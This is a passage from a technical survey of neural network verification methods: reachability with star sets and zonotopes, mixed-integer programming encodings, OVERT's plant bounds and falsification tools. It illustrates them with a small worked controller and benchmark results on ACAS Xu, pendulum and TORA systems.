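Their union is [-0.5, 0], which proves specification A. For specification B, the method adds the condition 0.5α < -0.4 to the second star. This leaves every α from -1 up to but not including -0.8. Since α is the starting state, these are all the states for which B fails, whereas Reluplex would have stopped after finding one.

In the worst case, a network with N neurons produces 2ᴺ stars, one for each activation pattern, and each star can gain one constraint per neuron. ExactReach, as implemented in the survey, goes through all the patterns of a layer, about 10¹⁵ for 50 neurons, and discards those that no input can produce. NNV never creates most of these patterns because it checks each neuron's range before splitting a star. In one ACAS Xu case, Tran and colleagues obtained only 421 stars.

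### Enclosing the set instead

An approximate method propagates a single set through the network, no matter how many neurons are unstable. Ai2, another method in the survey, cuts the set at each layer but joins the pieces into one enclosing set, originally a zonotope. Its developers later replaced these steps with a direct relaxation of each ReLU, which Liu and colleagues describe as more efficient.

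Suppose that the value z of an unstable neuron lies between l < 0 and u > 0. The exact constraint is h = max(0, z), whose graph is a bent line from (l, 0) through (0, 0) to (u, u). The triangle relaxation replaces this line with the triangle that has these three points as corners:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u(z - l)/(u - l).

This is the smallest convex region that contains the graph. An approximate star represents it exactly, with one new parameter for h and three new constraints. A zonotope cannot, so it uses a parallelogram with slope λ = u/(u - l). The neuron's output becomes

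h = λz - 0.5λl(1 + β),

where β is a new parameter between -1 and 1.

In the small controller, l = -1 and u = 1 for both neurons, so λ = 0.5. This gives h1 = 0.5x + 0.25 + 0.25β1 and h2 = -0.5x + 0.25 + 0.25β2. Substituting them into x' = x - h1 + 0.5 h2 leaves

x' = 0.25x - 0.125 - 0.25β1 + 0.125β2.

The centre is -0.125 and the absolute values of the three coefficients add up to 0.625, so the zonotope's range is [-0.75, 0.5]. This is much narrower than the [-2, 1.5] from interval arithmetic, because the terms in x partly cancel, but it is still too wide at both ends for specification A.

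The triangle relaxation gives [-0.5, 0.25]. The linear program minimizes x' by taking the largest h1 and the smallest h2 that the triangles allow, which gives the exact minimum, -0.5. It maximizes x' at x = 0, h1 = 0 and h2 = 0.5, although the real controller has h2 = 0 at x = 0. The relaxation therefore proves the lower limit in A but not the upper one. Of the zonotope, the triangle relaxation and the exact method, only the exact method proves A.

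The triangle is as tight as possible for a single neuron, so the remaining error comes from treating the two neurons separately. The smallest convex set containing all the points (x, h1, h2) that can occur has the corners (-1, 0, 1), (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0). At these corners x' equals -0.5, 0 and 0, which gives the exact range. Liu and colleagues mention a method, k-ReLU, that relaxes several neurons together in this way. However, finding such a set for a whole layer can take a great deal of computation.

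An over-approximation also cannot reliably produce a counterexample. For specification B, the triangle relaxation reaches -0.5 at every x between -1 and 0, but only the states below -0.8 violate B. If the linear program happens to return x = -1, running the controller confirms the violation, but if it returns x = -0.5, the controller gives x' = -0.25, which is allowed, and the verdict remains "unknown".

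### The experiments of 2019

Tran and colleagues tested both kinds of star on 17 ACAS Xu property-network pairs. They checked property 1 on one network, property 3 on five and property 4 on eleven, using the Reluplex numbering. The property holds in all 17 cases, so the test measured how well each method proves properties but not how well it finds violations.

The exact methods ran on 90 cores of a rented 96-core server, and the approximate methods ran on one core. Reluplex, which does not use multiple cores, had a time limit of 24 hours, and an older exact method that stores polytopes directly had a limit of one hour. The zonotope method follows the tool DeepZ, and the last method in the table follows DeepPoly, which keeps only one of the triangle's two lower edges to limit the number of constraints. Tran and colleagues reimplemented both in NNV, so the run times may not reflect those of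 the original tools.

| Method | Cores | Proved, out of 17 | Seconds per completed case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact stars | 90 | 17 | 6.3 to 1,481 |
| Reluplex | 1 | 17 | 42 to 5,986 |
| Exact polytopes | 90 | 10 | 233 to 2,759 |
| Approximate star | 1 | 16 | 5.5 to 13.8 |
| Zonotope | 1 | 5 | 0.05 to 0.10 |
| DeepPoly-style bounds | 1 | 6 | 5.3 to 6.4 |

Exact stars were on average about 19 times as fast as Reluplex, but most of this advantage came from the additional cores. For property 4 on one network, the star method took 790 seconds on a single core, and Reluplex took 653. The star method took 80 seconds with ten cores and 31 with 90. Stars are easy to process in parallel because each one continues through the network independently. The advantage over Reluplex was smallest, a factor of four, on property 1, which took both methods the longest.

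The approximate star was about 118 times as fast as Reluplex on average, using only one core. It returned "unknown" in one case, for property 3. The zonotope was faster still because it computes ranges by addition, whereas an approximate star needs linear programs that grow with each unstable neuron. But the zonotope left 12 of the 17 cases undecided.

DeepPoly-style bounds proved only one more case than the zonotope, and they are not always tighter. On the small controller, with h ≥ 0 as the only lower bound for both neurons, they give [-1, 1], which is wider than the zonotope's range.

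Computing the reachable set took about 95% of the exact method's time, and comparing it with the specification took the rest. Checking a second specification for the same input region therefore takes very little extra time, whereas Reluplex would have to start again. Tran and colleagues demonstrated this with a specification they made up, which forbids a score of at least 15.8 for "clear of conflict" together with a score of at most 15.09 for "strong right". Sixty of the 421 stars they had already computed for one network reached the forbidden scores. Assembling the complete set of failing inputs from these 60 stars took about one second.

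Tran and colleagues acknowledge that random simulation can find a single failing input efficiently. A complete set of failing inputs is more useful for tasks such as seeing how much of the input region is affected or generating examples for retraining the network.

The same paper also reports the largest disturbance per pixel for which each method could prove that a digit classifier with 784 inputs keeps its answer. On a network with five hidden layers and 140 neurons, the exact method proved the answer stable up to 0.0036. The approximate star reached 0.00269, DeepPoly-style bounds 0.00255 and the zonotope 0.00248. On a five-layer network with 250 neurons, the approximate star reached 0.0055 and the zonotope 0.0046. On two networks with a single hidden layer, all three approximations gave the same values. This fits the explanation that errors accumulate from layer to layer, although the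 search on these two networks was accurate only to 0.0001. The exact method exceeded its one-hour limit on every network except the smallest.

### Faster enumeration with nnenum

Each star that reaches the output corresponds to one path through the network, meaning one activation pattern that some input produces. In *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*, Bak, Tran and colleagues (2020) kept the exact method and the same set of paths, and tried to reduce the work on each path. They implemented the result in nnenum and measured every change on a laptop, testing properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks (180 instances) with a limit of ten minutes per instance.

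NNV processes all stars in one layer before it moves on to the next, which is close to a breadth-first search. nnenum searches depth-first, following one path to the output before it returns to the others. The order makes little difference when a property holds, because the program has to explore every path. When a property fails, the program can stop at the first path that reaches a violation. On one network that violates property 2, the breadth-first version found no violation in ten minutes, while the depth-first version found one in 0.7 seconds.

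Most of the other changes avoid linear programs. To decide whether a neuron is unstable, it is enough to know which signs its value can take. nnenum therefore stores one concrete point with every star. If the neuron's value at that point is positive, a single linear program for the minimum determines whether the value can also be negative. nnenum also keeps a zonotope that contains the star. If the value has only one sign over the zonotope, no linear program is necessary.

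Each cut makes the star smaller, so an unchanged zonotope would gradually become too loose to be useful. nnenum therefore shrinks the zonotope's parameter box after each cut. A simple geometric calculation using only the newest constraint worked better overall than computing the tightest box, which requires ten linear programs for five inputs.

The table shows how the time changed for property 3 on one network where the property holds. Each row includes the changes in the rows above it.

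| Change | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 534 |
| Depth-first search | 533 |
| Signs from the minimum and maximum instead of two copies of the star | 233 |
| A stored point to save linear programs | 116 |
| A zonotope around each star | 65 |
| Ranges for the whole layer before the first split | 50 |
| Shrinking the zonotope after each cut | 43 |
| Twelve parallel threads | 9 |

With all these changes, nnenum solved all 180 instances, the slowest in 408 seconds. On the same laptop with the same limit, NNV's exact method solved every instance of properties 3 and 4 but none of properties 1 and 2.

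For property 9, nnenum took 88 seconds and NNV took 12,576, although both tools reported 338,600 paths, so the number of paths does not explain the difference. Some of the gap may come from the implementation, since NNV is written in Matlab and nnenum in Python, but measurements of successive versions of nnenum show that changes to the algorithm account for a large share of it.

Bak and colleagues also ran NNV's approximate star on the 180 instances. It proved 68 of the 135 that hold, about half, so the 17 cases from 2019 were evidently easier than average. Exact enumeration was quick on all 68. The largest difference was on an instance of property 3, which took 1.2 seconds with the approximate star and 3.1 seconds with exact enumeration. On networks of this size, an approximation with a single set saves little time when it succeeds, and it fails on many of the instances where saving time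 would matter.

### Where enumeration becomes expensive

Exact enumeration explores every path even when the outputs are far from a violation. On the first of the 45 networks, Bak and colleagues found that the score that property 1 limits to 1500 never exceeds 1, so even a very loose enclosure would be enough to prove the property. Yet nnenum took 10 seconds, while Neurify, which starts with loose bounds and splits only when they fail, took 0.1 seconds.

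Neurify was faster than nnenum on every instance of property 1, but it timed out on seven instances of property 2, all of which nnenum solved. On instances of properties 2 to 4 that took more than about two seconds, nnenum was generally faster.

The size of the input region also affects the running time. Property 7 covers the entire input space of its network, and nnenum explored hundreds of millions of paths before it found a violation after 5,948 seconds. Neurify found one in 804 seconds. Splitting the work among more processors reduces the time. Property 2 on one network has 484,555 paths, which took 655 seconds on one core of the laptop and about 15 seconds on a server with 48 cores. But the number of paths can double with each additional unstable neuron, and processors cannot be added at that rate.

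Bak and colleagues could also analyze image networks with thousands of neurons and hundreds of inputs if the disturbances were small enough. They concluded that exact enumeration is the wrong approach for such networks and that enclosures with refinement would probably work better.

*nnenum*, a later paper on the tool, describes a version that combines the two by trying fast enclosures and splitting ReLUs where the enclosures are too loose. This version outperformed all other tools in the ACAS Xu category of the first neural network verification competition in 2020, sometimes by orders of magnitude.

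NNV has instead expanded to more types of network and to closed loops. It gained a form of star set for convolutional networks, which process images, and methods that combine star sets for a controller with enclosures for its plant. On the ACAS Xu networks, it was still well behind nnenum in the 2025 competition. It proved about half of the instances that hold, close to what its approximate star method achieved alone in 2020, although the time limits and computers differed.

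Exact enumeration gives exact results only if the arithmetic is also exact. Like Reluplex, NNV and the 2020 version of nnenum solve their linear programs with floating-point numbers. Bak and colleagues did not account for rounding errors, mainly, they said, because no linear programming solver was both fast and able to round outward. The four tools in their comparison gave the same verdict wherever more than one finished, which makes gross errors unlikely, but a tool could still get the sign wrong for a neuron whose value is very close to zero.

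## Mixed-integer programming: a controlled pendulum over several steps

An optimizer can skip much of the work of exact enumeration because one bound can rule out a violation for many activation patterns at once. Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) combines linear constraints with variables restricted to whole numbers. Together, these can represent every ReLU exactly and describe a controller and its plant over several steps.

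### From a specification to an optimization problem

A verifier can check a specification by maximizing the amount by which the output violates it, subject to the network's equations and the limits on the input. If the maximum is positive, the input that attains it is a counterexample. Otherwise the specification holds, and the absolute value of the maximum is the margin.

For the small controller, specification A limits x' to [-0.6, 0.1], so the two possible violations are x' - 0.1 and -0.6 - x'. Both have a maximum of -0.1, so A holds with a margin of 0.1. For specification B, the violation is -0.4 - x', which reaches 0.1 at x = -1, so B fails there.

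If only a yes-or-no answer is needed, the verifier can drop the objective and search for any input that violates the specification, which is a feasibility problem. Strong and colleagues argue that the maximum is often more informative, for example when an engineer wants to know how far a small error in a camera image could turn a car's steering wheel. The solver can also use the same constraints to find the smallest disturbance that causes a failure. For specification B, minimizing |x| subject to x' ≤ -0.4 gives 0.8.

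### One binary variable per ReLU

The linear steps of the network enter the program unchanged. For a ReLU with input z and output h, suppose that z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, where u is now an upper bound and not the command. The encoding adds a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ z - l(1 - a), h ≤ ua.

The variable a indicates whether the ReLU is off (a = 0) or on (a = 1). If a = 0, the first and last constraints force h to be 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. If a = 1, the second and third force h to equal z, and the first then requires z ≥ 0.

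Both ReLUs of the small controller have l = -1 and u = 1, so the program contains two binary variables:

- h1 ≥ 0, h1 ≥ x, h1 ≤ x + 1 - a1, h1 ≤ a1
- h2 ≥ 0, h2 ≥ -x, h2 ≤ -x + 1 - a2, h2 ≤ a2

Maximizing x' = x - h1 + 0.5 h2 under these constraints gives 0, and minimizing it gives -0.5, which is the exact range.

A MILP solver starts with an easier problem in which each binary can take any value from 0 to 1. The constraints then allow the largest h when a = (z - l)/(u - l). This reproduces the triangle relaxation and its range of [-0.5, 0.25] for the example. The upper end of this range depends on the fractional value a2 = 0.5.

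The solver removes such fractions by branching. With a2 = 0, h2 is 0 and x cannot be negative, so x' = x - h1 is at most 0. With a2 = 1, h2 equals -x and x cannot be positive, so x' = 0.5x - h1 is again at most 0. The solver needs only three linear programs to establish the maximum and never has to branch on a1.

Throughout the search, the solver keeps the best solution it has found and a bound that no solution can exceed. It discards any branch whose own bound is no better than that solution. If the solver runs out of time, the overall bound is still valid. For example, the bound of 0.25 from the first linear program would already be enough to prove a specification with an upper limit of 0.3.

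### Why the bounds matter

*An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks* (Lomuscio and Maganti, 2017) introduced the encoding used in the tool NSVerify. The encoding also has one binary variable per ReLU, but it replaces -l and u with a single "sufficiently large" constant M. Lomuscio and Maganti proved that a set of outputs is reachable exactly when the resulting program has a solution.

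One test of the method used a controller that balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. The network had three hidden layers of 16 ReLUs and two outputs, one scoring each push. Three specifications required the score for pushing right to exceed the score for pushing left by a given amount, either when the pole leaned to the right or when the cart was near the left end of its track. NSVerify proved all three. A fourth specification covered a larger region near the left end, and the solver found a state there in which the controller pushed the wrong way. Each query took less than 0.1 seconds. On a larger network for swinging up a two-link robot arm, a mixed-integer program with 173 binary variables took 3.3 seconds to solve, and one with 192 took 47 seconds.

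Any large enough M gives the correct optimum, but a larger M weakens the relaxation. In the small example, the relaxed range for x' is [-M/2, M/4]. With M = 1 this is [-0.5, 0.25], as before, but with M = 100 it is [-50, 25], and the first linear program's bounds are almost useless.

A large M also causes numerical problems, because solvers accept values very close to 0 or 1 as whole numbers. If the tolerance is 10⁻⁵ and M is a million, a ReLU that should be off can have an output of 10. Running the network on a counterexample shows whether it is real, but a rounding error that hides a real counterexample is harder to notice. To guard against this, Lomuscio and Maganti allowed small deviations in the network's equations and accepted a solution if the deviations totalled at most 10⁻⁶, or 10⁻⁴ for problems with binary inputs. Such precautions have limits. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025)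 describes networks with hidden behaviour triggered by rounding, which the tool MIPVerify wrongly certified as robust.

MIPVerify, which Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) presented in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, computes bounds l and u for each neuron before the main search. It starts with interval arithmetic. If the resulting range has only one sign, the ReLU is stable and needs no binary variable. Otherwise, MIPVerify solves linear programs to tighten the bounds. It computes the bounds for the input region in the specification, not for all valid inputs.

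Tjeng and colleagues removed these features one at a time on a classifier of handwritten digits with 4,804 ReLUs. The full method took an average of 3.5 seconds per image to decide whether changes of up to 0.1 per pixel could change the classification. Skipping interval arithmetic and using only linear programs to compute the bounds raised the average to 7.8 seconds. Using bounds that hold for all valid inputs raised it to 58 seconds, not counting the hour needed to compute those bounds once. Using a single M for each neuron in place of l and u raised it to 4,598 seconds.

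The number of unstable ReLUs was a much better guide to the running time than the total number:

| Digit classifier | ReLUs | Unstable, on average | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, trained with certified bounds | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 |
| Same architecture, trained on adversarial examples | 4,804 | 546 | 136 |
| Larger convolutional network, trained with certified bounds | 48,064 | 312 | 46 |
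| One hidden layer, trained with certified bounds | 500 | 298 | 312 |

The smallest network took the longest because more than half of its ReLUs were unstable. MIPVerify could also rule out some wrong digits in advance for the other three networks, but none for this one.

Tjeng and colleagues report that MIPVerify was two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest change that alters a classification, although they took Reluplex's times from another paper. But on the ACAS Xu property in the survey by Liu and colleagues, Reluplex reached a verdict and MIPVerify did not. Strong and colleagues, who extended Marabou to solve optimization problems, found that their extension and MIPVerify performed well on different benchmarks. Small changes to an image leave most ReLUs stable, whereas the ACAS Xu regions cover a wide range of encounters, which probably explains part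 of the difference.

### Alternating local and global search

A solver can spend a long time improving a solution that a simple local search would improve at once. Sherlock, a tool from Dutta, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks*, therefore alternates between two kinds of search. To find the maximum output, it does the following:

1. Choose an input and follow the gradient upwards, using a linear program to find the best step within the current activation pattern.
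2. When local search stops improving the output, take its value v and use a MILP to look for any input with an output of at least v + δ, where δ is a small tolerance.
3. If there is such an input, return to local search from there. If not, report v + δ as the upper bound.

Each round raises the value by at least δ, so the procedure must end, and the reported bound exceeds the true maximum by at most δ. The same procedure in reverse bounds the minimum. In the small example with δ = 0.001, a search for the minimum of x' might start at x = 0.5, where x' and its gradient are both 0. Local search cannot move from there, but the MILP finds a state with x' ≤ -0.001, say x = -0.3. Local search then moves to x = -1, where x' = -0.5. The next MILP has no solution, so the reported minimum is -0.501.

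Dutta and colleagues applied Sherlock to a controller with three inputs and hidden layers of 300 and 200 neurons. Sherlock showed that the command stays between -2.688 and 3.003 for all states in the training region. On random networks with ten inputs and 250 neurons, its success depended strongly on how many weights were nonzero. With a 20-minute limit, it solved 99 of 100 networks when 5% of the weights were nonzero, eight when 20% were, and none when half were. Reluplex solved 32 of the sparsest networks and none of the others, but it had to find each range through a series of yes-or-no queries.

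### Adding steps

A closed-loop program contains a copy of the network and the plant for every time step, and the next state computed by one copy is the input to the following copy. For two steps of the small controller, the program has three states, x₀, x₁ and x₂, and four ReLUs. If the only bounds on x₁ are [-2, 1.5], from interval arithmetic, all four ReLUs are unstable, so the program has four binary variables with 16 combinations.

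If the verifier first computes the exact range of x₁, [-0.5, 0], the second copy needs no binary variables because its first ReLU is always off and its second is always on. This makes x₂ = 0.5x₁. The program then has only two binary variables and returns the exact two-step range, [-0.25, 0].

In general, a controller with N ReLUs can require up to NT binary variables over T steps. A verifier can avoid this growth by computing a box around the reachable states after each step and starting the next step from that box. With only one state variable, as in the example above, this loses no precision, but with two or more the box can include combinations of values that no run can reach. Suppose the plant rotates a square of states by 45 degrees at each step. After eight steps, the square is back where it started. If the verifier replaces the states with a box after every step, the box grows by a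 factor of √2 each time and ends up 16 times as wide as the square. This growth is called the wrapping effect.

### Bounding the plant with OVERT

Most plants also contain nonlinear functions, which a MILP cannot represent exactly. Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues (2021) addressed this in *OVERT* by enclosing the functions between piecewise-linear bounds. Their main example is an upright pendulum with angle θ and angular velocity ω. With their values for its mass, length and gravity and a time step of 0.1, the equations are

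θ' = θ + 0.1ω
ω' = ω + 0.2 sin θ + 0.8u,

where u is again the command, a torque at the pivot. OVERT first gives each nonlinear function of one variable a name of its own, here v = sin θ. For more complicated plants, it breaks the equations down into additions and functions of one variable. It replaces a product xy of positive numbers with exp(log x + log y), for instance, and shifts variables that can be negative.

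OVERT then bounds each function from above and below. Where the function curves upwards, straight lines between points on the graph lie above it and tangents lie below it. Where it curves downwards, the reverse is true. For x² on [0, 1], one line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) is up to 0.25 too high. Two lines that meet at (0.5, 0.25) reduce the largest error to 0.0625. OVERT chooses the break points to minimize the area between the bound and the function, and adds a small gap to allow for rounding. In the experiments, Sidrane and colleagues used enough pieces to keep the relative error below 2%.

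The resulting bounds are piecewise linear, so binary variables can encode them as they do ReLUs. Because the bounds over-approximate the plant, any property proved with them also holds for the original system, but the user has to check any counterexample by running the original system from the same starting state.

OVERT can compute reachable sets in three ways. The concrete method computes a box after every step. The symbolic method keeps several steps in a single program and computes a box only at the end, which is tighter but takes much longer as the number of steps grows. The hybrid method computes boxes for single steps, which OVERT always needs to know the range over which to bound each function. At chosen steps, it replaces the box with a tighter one from a symbolic calculation that starts from the previous replacement. Each box requires two optimizations per state variable, one for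 the minimum and one for the maximum. OVERT uses the solver's bounds rather than the best solutions it finds, so the box is an over-approximation even when the solver stops slightly short of the optimum.

### The pendulum and a harder system

In the first test, the pendulum starts between 1 and 1.2 radians from vertical with a velocity between 0 and 0.2, and the angle must not fall below -0.2167 radians during the next 25 steps. The controller has two hidden layers of 25 ReLUs and learned to imitate a conventional optimal controller. A single program for all 25 steps could therefore contain 1,250 binary variables for the network alone. The hybrid method used symbolic calculations only at steps 10, 20 and 25, and proved the property in 99 seconds. The concrete method could not prove it because its boxes were too loose. With 50 ReLUs in each layer, the concrete method failed again after less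 than four minutes, while the hybrid method succeeded in just under twelve minutes.

The harder system, TORA, is a cart on a spring, with a rotating weight inside that can push the cart back and forth. It has four state variables, and the specification requires the first to stay in [-2, 2] for 15 steps. The smallest TORA controller has three hidden layers of 25 ReLUs. Using a 12-hour time limit, Sidrane and colleagues compared OVERT with NNV's approximate star method and with dReal, a general solver for nonlinear constraints.

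| System | dReal | NNV | OVERT, reachable sets | OVERT, feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 50 ReLUs, 25 steps | Timeout | Not proved, 483 s | Proved, 99 s | Proved, 77 s |
| TORA, 75 ReLUs, 15 steps | Proved, 12,655 s | Timeout | Proved, 232 s | Proved, 79 s |

These baselines are not very strong. At the time, NNV handled only continuous-time plants, so Sidrane and colleagues had to add support for discrete steps. On the pendulum, NNV's sets eventually stopped containing the true states, probably because of numerical errors. dReal was not designed for systems that evolve over time, so the problem had to be translated for it.

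The last column shows the times for feasibility problems, in which OVERT checks at each step whether any run can violate the specification. Each check starts from the original starting states, so the looseness of the boxes matters less, and the solver does not need to find an optimum. The difference was largest for the TORA controller with three layers of 100 ReLUs, where computing reachable sets took a little over 18 hours and the feasibility problems took less than nine minutes. Sidrane and colleagues suspect that the wide layers make the optimizations especially hard, but they did not test this.

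As with star sets, however, computed reachable sets can answer further questions. In a third example, a car was supposed to reach a goal region within ten steps. The reachable sets never touched the region, so every run failed. This was also the only example in which OVERT found real counterexamples. Since any starting state would have given one, the experiments provide little evidence of how often OVERT produces false counterexamples.

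Adding ReLUs to the network affected the solving time much more than adding pieces to the bounds on the plant's functions. The number of state variables also mattered less than one might expect. An adaptive cruise control system with six state variables and 55 steps took only 1.24 times as long as the larger pendulum controller. The arrangement of the ReLUs made a large difference. A car controller with 300 ReLUs in one layer took less than 15 minutes, while a TORA controller with 300 ReLUs in three layers took 18 hours, though the car also had a shorter horizon. Training a TORA controller to have fewer nonzero weights sped up the computation significantly, which is consistent with Sherlock's results on sparse networks.

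All of these proofs concern the equations in discrete time. Sidrane and colleagues stress that a discretized system differs fundamentally from the continuous one, so the pendulum result does not cover what happens between steps or the discretization error. OVERT can enclose smooth activation functions as it does the plant's functions, and it gave tight sets for a pendulum controller with 25 tanh neurons, but Sidrane and colleagues did not expect this to scale as well as ReLUs. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026), which uses mixed-integer programming to prove stability, notes that quadratic terms turn a MILP into a generally nonconvex quadratic program that takes longer to solve.

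### Newer encodings

OVERT bounds functions of one variable at a time. In *Polyhedral Enclosures*, Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues (2025) instead enclose functions of several variables. They place a grid over the domain, compute a lower and an upper value at each grid point, and connect these values across triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents. They then encode the enclosure and the network together as a MILP. They report that their algorithm, OvertPoly, outperforms both OVERT's implementation and CORA on a set of closed-loop benchmarks, but concede that such methods, including OVERT, often require too much computation to be practical.

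Hybrid zonotopes bring the binary variables into the description of the set itself. As *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) defines them, they have the form

x = c + Gα + Hβ, with Aα + Bβ = d,

where every αⱼ lies between -1 and 1 and every βⱼ is either -1 or 1. Each choice of the β values gives one convex piece, so k binary variables can describe up to 2ᵏ pieces. A verifier can carry such a set from layer to layer, as in a reachability method, but has to solve a mixed-integer problem to determine whether the set touches an unsafe region.

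The small controller shows what a good description can achieve. Its states and next states are the points

(x, x') = h1 (1, 0) + h2 (-1, -0.5), with 0 ≤ h1 ≤ a and 0 ≤ h2 ≤ 1 - a,

where a is 0 or 1. Rescaling the variables and turning the inequalities into equations gives a hybrid zonotope. It needs one binary variable where the earlier encoding needed two, because the two ReLUs are never on together. If a can take fractions, the constraints become h1 + h2 ≤ 1 with both at least 0, and x' still ranges over exactly [-0.5, 0]. A single linear program therefore proves specification A.

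*Sharp Hybrid Zonotopes* (Glunt, Robbins and colleagues, 2025) calls a description sharp if letting its integer variables take fractional values gives the smallest convex set that contains all the pieces. Sharp descriptions help mixed-integer solvers converge faster. MIPVerify's encoding is sharp for a single ReLU but, as Tjeng and colleagues point out, not when the ReLU's input is a combination of other variables. Glunt and colleagues give a way to make a hybrid zonotope sharp and demonstrate it on a ReLU network. Other researchers have extended hybrid zonotopes to networks with memory. The 2026 paper covers recurrent controllers, and *Automated Functional Decomposition for Hybrid Zonotope Over-approximations with Application to LSTM Networks* (2025) covers LSTMs, a widely used type of network with memory.

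The developers of OvertPoly have since moved away from MILP solvers, partly because MILP encodings restrict the choice of activation functions. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande and colleagues present the CLIPPER algorithm. It still represents all time steps together, which preserves the relationships between them, but it computes its bounds by propagation on a graphics processor.

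## Searching for a failing run: pendulum, airplane and magnetic levitation

Reluplex, star sets and mixed-integer programs can all find counterexamples, but much of their computation goes into ruling out regions that contain none. If the aim is only to find a failure, a program can run the controller and the plant from a chosen starting state, check whether the run violates the specification, and try another state if it does not. This approach, called falsification, needs no bounds on the network or the plant, so it works on any system that a computer can simulate. Its only possible verdicts are "falsified" and "unknown".

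### Scoring a run

Some runs that satisfy a specification come much closer to failing than others. Falsification tools measure this with a score that is positive if the run satisfies the specification and negative if it violates it. Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, describe eight such tools and call the score robustness. For the specification "x is always at most c", the score is

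min over t of c - x(t),

which is the smallest distance to the limit at any time during the run. If a car's speed must stay below 120, a run that peaks at 90 scores 30 and a run that peaks at 118 scores 2. The next simulation should therefore resemble the second run.

A specification with a deadline, such as "x falls to c or below within T seconds", needs only one moment at which x is low enough. Its score is

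max over t from 0 to T of c - x(t).

Larger specifications combine these scores, taking the minimum for "and" and the maximum for "or". The combined score can hide information. Suppose the car must also keep its engine below 4,750 revolutions per minute. The distance to the speed limit is at most 120, while the distance to the engine limit is often in the thousands, so the minimum usually reflects only the speed, and a search guided by it would largely ignore the engine. ForeSee, one of the tools in the competition, avoids this by choosing one part of the specification at a time and trying to violate that part.

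### Choosing the next input

For the small controller, specification B requires x' to be at least -0.4, so the score is x' + 0.4. The score is 0.4 for every positive x and 0.5x + 0.4 for every negative x, so it is negative for the failing states, where x is below -0.8.

Uniform random sampling makes no use of the score, and ten samples all miss the failing states with a probability of about 0.35.

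Low-discrepancy sampling does not use the score either, but it spreads the points more evenly. The simplest such sequence keeps halving the gaps between its points. On [-1, 1], it begins with 0, -0.5, 0.5, -0.75, 0.25, -0.25, 0.75 and -0.875. The eighth point gives x' = -0.4375, which violates B. After 15 points, no gap is wider than 0.125, so the sequence cannot miss a failing interval of length 0.2. Sobol sequences extend this idea to several inputs, but the number of points needed to fill the space evenly grows exponentially with the number of inputs, as with a grid.

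Gradient descent changes the input in the direction that lowers the score fastest. For negative x the slope of the score is 0.5, so with a step size of 0.5 each step lowers x by 0.25. Starting from x = -0.2, the search moves to -0.45, -0.7 and then -0.95, where x' = -0.475 and B fails. From a positive x the search never moves, like Sherlock's local search. The usual remedy is to restart from several random points. Half of all starting points are negative, so the probability that ten random starts all miss the failure is about one in a thousand.

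Projected gradient descent, the standard version for neural networks, moves the input back into the allowed region whenever a step leaves it. Kaulen and colleagues describe a set of image classification problems whose proposers ran this method with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts and removed every case where it found a violation. For a closed loop, the program also has to differentiate through the plant at every time step, and many simulators do not provide derivatives.

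Surrogate-based search avoids derivatives by fitting a simple model to the runs simulated so far. It searches this model for a failure, which takes little computation, and then simulates the most promising input. In the small example, the states -0.2 and -0.6 have scores of 0.3 and 0.1. A straight line through these two points predicts a score of -0.1 at x = -1, and a third simulation confirms it. Two samples at positive x would give a flat line and no guidance. Bayesian optimization reduces this risk by using a model that also estimates the uncertainty of its predictions, which can direct the search to states far from those already simulated.

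Evolutionary search simulates a group of candidates, keeps those with the lowest scores and generates new candidates near them. On specification B, a single candidate with negative x is enough to lead the search towards the failure. ForeSee uses CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that also adapts how far and in which directions it spreads the new candidates.

### The double pendulum and the airplane

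In the 2026 closed-loop competition, Sasaki and colleagues report that CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach falsified the "more robust" controller of a double pendulum. The pendulum has two links with a motor torque on each, and the controller is supposed to keep it upright. Its state consists of the two links' angles from the vertical and their angular velocities, all of which start between 1.0 and 1.3. The controller updates the torques every 0.02 seconds, and all four values must stay between -1.5 and 1.5 for 0.4 seconds. The score of a run is therefore

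min over t and i of 1.5 - |xᵢ(t)|,

where i runs over the four state variables.

The obvious place to look for a failure is the corner (1.3, 1.3, 1.3, 1.3), where both links lean as far as the specification allows and are falling outwards as fast as it allows. The score there is only 0.2. CROWN-Reach simulated a run from this corner and found a violation. JuliaReach detected the violation from the same corner within 18 control periods, or 0.36 seconds.

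Two of the tools proved the "less robust" controller safe. That controller only has to keep the four values between -1.7 and 2, although it must do so for a full second, so the result does not mean that it is better.

The airplane has twelve state variables. It starts at the origin without rotating, and its three velocity components and three orientation angles can each be anywhere from 0 to 1. For two seconds, its sideways position and all three angles must stay between -1 and 1. JuliaReach again used the highest starting values, and the sideways position left this range within seven control periods, or 0.7 seconds. According to the benchmark's equations, the airplane initially moves sideways at about 1.27 units per second from this state. At constant speed it would cross the limit after about 0.79 seconds, so the controller did not slow the drift in time.

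| Tool | Double pendulum, seconds | Airplane, seconds |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| CROWN-Reach | 1.2 | 6.1 |
| JuliaReach | 0.4 | 1.9 |

A counterexample does not always mean that the controller is at fault. The same tools falsified several instances of VerticalCAS, a collision avoidance system in which neural networks advise a pilot every second whether to climb or descend. In this benchmark, the pilot's aircraft is descending towards an intruder 129 to 133 feet below and must stay more than 100 feet from it vertically for ten seconds. CORA and CROWN-Reach each took less than a tenth of a second to find failures for descent rates of 25.5 and 28.5 feet per second.

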